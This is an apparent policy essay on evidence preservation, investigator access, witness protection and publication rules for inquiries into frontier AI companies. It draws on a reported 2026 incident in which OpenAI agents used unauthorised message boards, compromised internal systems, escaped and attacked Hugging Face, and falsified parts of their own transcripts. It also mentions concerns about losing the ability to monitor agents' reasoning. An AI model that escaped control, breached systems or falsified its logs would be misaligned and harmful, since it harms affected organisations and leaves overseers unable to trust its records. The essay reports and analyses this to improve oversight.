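Some evidence was permanently lost to Britain's Covid inquiry. About 5,000 WhatsApp messages were missing from Boris Johnson's old phone, covering the end of January to early June 2020, a period that includes the weeks when he decided on the first lockdown. Johnson denied deleting them, and experts could not recover them. Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, said he had changed phones several times and had no backup.

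Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister during the pandemic, assured a reporter in August 2021 that she would disclose her messages. In January 2024 she admitted to the inquiry that she had deleted them, though she said the government had formally recorded anything important. The inquiry still saw some of her messages because her former chief of staff had kept copies.

Evidence can be lost before an inquiry is announced, whether or not anyone meant to hide it. In April 2021, Johnson's principal private secretary, Martin Reynolds, set a WhatsApp group to delete its messages automatically, four weeks before Johnson announced the inquiry. Reynolds said he could not remember why, and suggested that he might have been worried about leaks. A duty to preserve evidence from the date of the announcement would have come too late for those messages, as would the existing British offence of destroying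 an inquiry's evidence.

Frontier AI developers should therefore have to keep records before anyone proposes an inquiry. The duty could begin when managers first consider training or releasing a frontier model or weakening a safeguard, and last for ten years. It should cover the records in the table, the relevant saved models and their logs, and any personal phone that an executive uses for work. The company would have to switch off automatic deletion and make one senior person legally responsible for compliance.

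Storing a model costs much less than training it. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Security is the bigger problem, since a thief who copied that drive would have the model. The company could keep the files encrypted on its own premises if it also kept the key.

A company could help prove that it had not altered its files by regularly depositing a hash of each one with an outside body. A hash is a short code computed from a file that doesn't reveal what the file contains, and an altered file would produce a different hash. The hashes would not prove that the files had been accurate or complete to begin with, which is a concern with AI agents' logs.

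### METR's six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach was a useful test of what outsiders can learn inside an AI company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their access and its limits in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI did not pay them, but gave them free use of its models, a benefit they valued at about $400,000.

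The investigators' first visit, at the end of July, lasted two days. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of an intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps in their evidence, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen because the agents had used a shared message board. The investigators substantially revised their report after each return visit. If they had stopped after the first visit, they would have based their conclusions on a much smaller sample that the company had selected.

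By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they found forthcoming. This was generous access for a company to give voluntarily within weeks of an embarrassing failure.

But OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI requested about whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. They excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its plans to fix the problem. None of the questions covered what managers had known or whether competition had hurried them. METR's report therefore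 cannot settle the allegation in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape in the weeks before the attack.

The investigators also could not run the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. Agents had falsified parts of at least 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the falsification the investigators found was small and obvious, but they could not rule out other falsification that was better hidden.

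There was also far too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They admitted that the agents made mistakes that nobody noticed for some time. The evidence included transcripts from the same model, so the investigators were relying on one of the models they were investigating. An inquiry should at least repeat important parts of such an analysis with another company's model.

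OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators said the report noted any other removals that were important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged worrying that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and said this had influenced some of their drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. Investigators who could compel access would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

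A subpoena does not always produce more evidence than voluntary access, however. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued the company on 16 November. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that it received public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". No court has tested this account, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If the state is right, three invited researchers saw much more of OpenAI's evidence than Bonta obtained by subpoena. An inquiry would want both subpoenas for the records a company withholds and researchers on site who know what else exists.

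### The promise of "employee-like access"

Outside evaluators have often worked under tight restrictions. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access".

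Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally protected documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom, and those on its lowest tier need approval to publish.

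OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. The terms vary, but they fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce, one of the four, will have six weeks on site and can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, but cannot publish results about unreleased models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

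Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded another safety research group, said none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

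Apollo also cannot publish what it learned only from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This rule could prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a finding, but a public inquiry could not accept it, because people's memories are often the only record of dissent and the company would be deciding whether to confirm evidence against itself. Apollo may at least say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

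Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say on too much of what the assessors investigate. That is a fair criticism of the claim to independence, but no law required OpenAI to admit any assessors. Anthropic's terms on publication are considerably better. Both companies have asked evaluators to study risks and safeguards, not why executives chose a release date. These evaluators would therefore be more useful as witnesses to an inquiry than as a substitute for one, and their unredacted reports would be useful as dated evidence.

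### Would the law protect a witness?

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in early October. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak, the main technical contact for METR, said OpenAI told him verbally that he was being dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported that he believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denied punishing them for raising concerns.

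Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissals, but employees may become more cautious whatever the reason for them. In their open letter, the three researchers wrote that OpenAI's statements about them might have made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

A California law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report the danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The law would not normally protect someone for telling METR, a private organisation. It might protect Korbak for his internal warnings if they concerned a serious enough danger to qualify, but he would still have to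 dispute OpenAI's explanation for dismissing him.

The law also covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A finance manager who heard executives cut safety testing to beat a rival would probably fall outside it. A broader California law protects employees who testify to a public body, but only if they reasonably believe their information reveals a breach of the law. A decision made in the AI race may be reckless without being illegal, so this law may not protect a key witness either.

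Federal law protects people who report particular offences, such as misleading investors. Threatening a witness to obstruct a congressional investigation is a crime, but a prosecution would not restore a fired witness's job. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI workers who report serious dangers as well as illegal conduct.

British law gives better protection to someone who testifies to an official inquiry. An 1892 statute makes it a crime to punish witnesses for evidence they gave in good faith to a statutory inquiry or a parliamentary committee. It does not clearly cover an employee who approaches an inquiry privately and never testifies. General whistleblowing law may protect that employee if they reasonably believe that somebody's health or safety is in danger, but it sets stricter conditions for reports to outsiders than for reports to an employer or an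 approved regulator.

An inquiry can reduce the risk to willing witnesses by ordering them to testify. A confidentiality agreement generally cannot excuse a witness from obeying a valid subpoena, and the company would find it harder to accuse that witness of leaking. The law creating an inquiry should also protect anyone who gives it honest evidence, whatever their job and whether or not the conduct they describe was illegal. It should let a court order an employer to reinstate anyone unfairly dismissed.

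### Who may read the evidence, and who decides what to publish?

Material about frontier AI can be dangerous or commercially valuable, so an inquiry could use three levels of access. A small group of staff with security clearance would examine everything, including saved models and unredacted logs. They would work on secure premises, as the Church Committee's investigators did when reading some CIA files. All the inquiry's members would receive summaries detailed enough to support each finding. The public would receive the report and its supporting documents, with only unsafe material withheld.

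The members would depend heavily on their staff, as most 9/11 commissioners depended on four readers of the President's Daily Briefs. So any member should be able to demand the original behind a summary. Staff should also keep a list of what they have read and left out, so members know what to ask for.

The party under investigation should not decide what the public can read. The Cabinet Secretary decided which government papers Chilcot's panel could publish, and OpenAI had a similar power over METR's report. In a British statutory inquiry, the chair can already decide whether a company's commercially sensitive documents stay private, although ministers can also restrict publication. A congressional committee can vote to publish what it has obtained, but it may lack the technical knowledge to judge the danger of doing so.

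An AI inquiry could use the following procedure:

1. The inquiry tells the company or government what it intends to publish.
2. The other side has 21 days to object to particular passages and explain what harm each would cause.
3. A judge with security clearance, who has no other role in the inquiry, decides with help from an independent technical adviser. Embarrassment and legal liability are not grounds for withholding a passage.
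4. The published report marks every omission, gives the general reason for it, and states whether it affects a finding.

Governments would resist giving a judge the final decision on publishing military or intelligence secrets, and in the United States the president might have a constitutional argument against it. If a government must keep a veto, a minister or the president should have to use it personally and in writing, and the inquiry should be free to disclose that the veto was used.

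METR has already done something similar to the judge's task. METR (2025) read both the full and redacted drafts of an Anthropic report on the risk that the company's models might sabotage its work, and found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) reviewed the redactions in a later Anthropic report against four published criteria. METR could only comment on the redactions, but its reviews show that a qualified outsider can judge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee may be able to act on the findings, but it could not replace the judge because it belongs to the organisation under assessment.

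### Would disclosure help rivals or attackers?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything about its safety work because malicious people could use some of it, and other information, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. These are good reasons to withhold a working method of attack or the design of a model, but an inquiry would rarely need to publish either to explain why a company took a risk.

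The records that matter most to the five questions are harder to publish. A company's estimate of its rivals may reveal how it obtained the information, and a record of how it divided its computing power may reveal its plans to competitors. But such plans lose their value quickly in a fast-moving industry. A judge could let the inquiry publish these records after a delay, or publish a range instead of an exact figure. The public could then learn that a company had used less than a tenth of its computing power on safety without learning what it did with the rest.

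Secrecy has risks too, because a company cannot prepare for a failure that its competitors have hidden. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that sharing more about incidents and how well safeguards work would help others learn from them (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

A single archive of several AI companies' secrets would be a target for spies. The inquiry should therefore leave models and logs in secure rooms at each company, under an independent custodian's control, and copy only what it needs for its findings.

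### Would people stop writing things down?

People who expect investigators to read their messages may use the telephone instead. The Covid inquiry found some evidence of such caution. In one exchange, a senior Scottish civil servant reminded colleagues that the public could request their messages under freedom of information law, and told them where to find the button that clears a chat. Stronger disclosure rules would probably lead some executives to take similar precautions.

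But a large AI company could not stop keeping records altogether. Hundreds of people may work on a model, and they need written test results, schedules and allocations of computing power to do their jobs. The records most at risk are those an inquiry most needs, the records of candid doubts and of the reasons for decisions.

The law could require executives to write down their reasons before making a race decision. In a short signed statement, they would name the rival they feared, the evidence for that fear, the alternatives they had rejected and any written objections from staff. Executives might have lawyers draft the statement to give away as little as possible, but it would still commit them to a version of the facts that an inquiry could compare with the test results and their rivals' files. If the statement was missing, the inquiry could hold that against the company.

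Junior employees need a different rule, because they may stop recording objections if they expect their names to be published. An inquiry could publish a warning and name the executive who received it, but withhold the name of the employee who wrote it.
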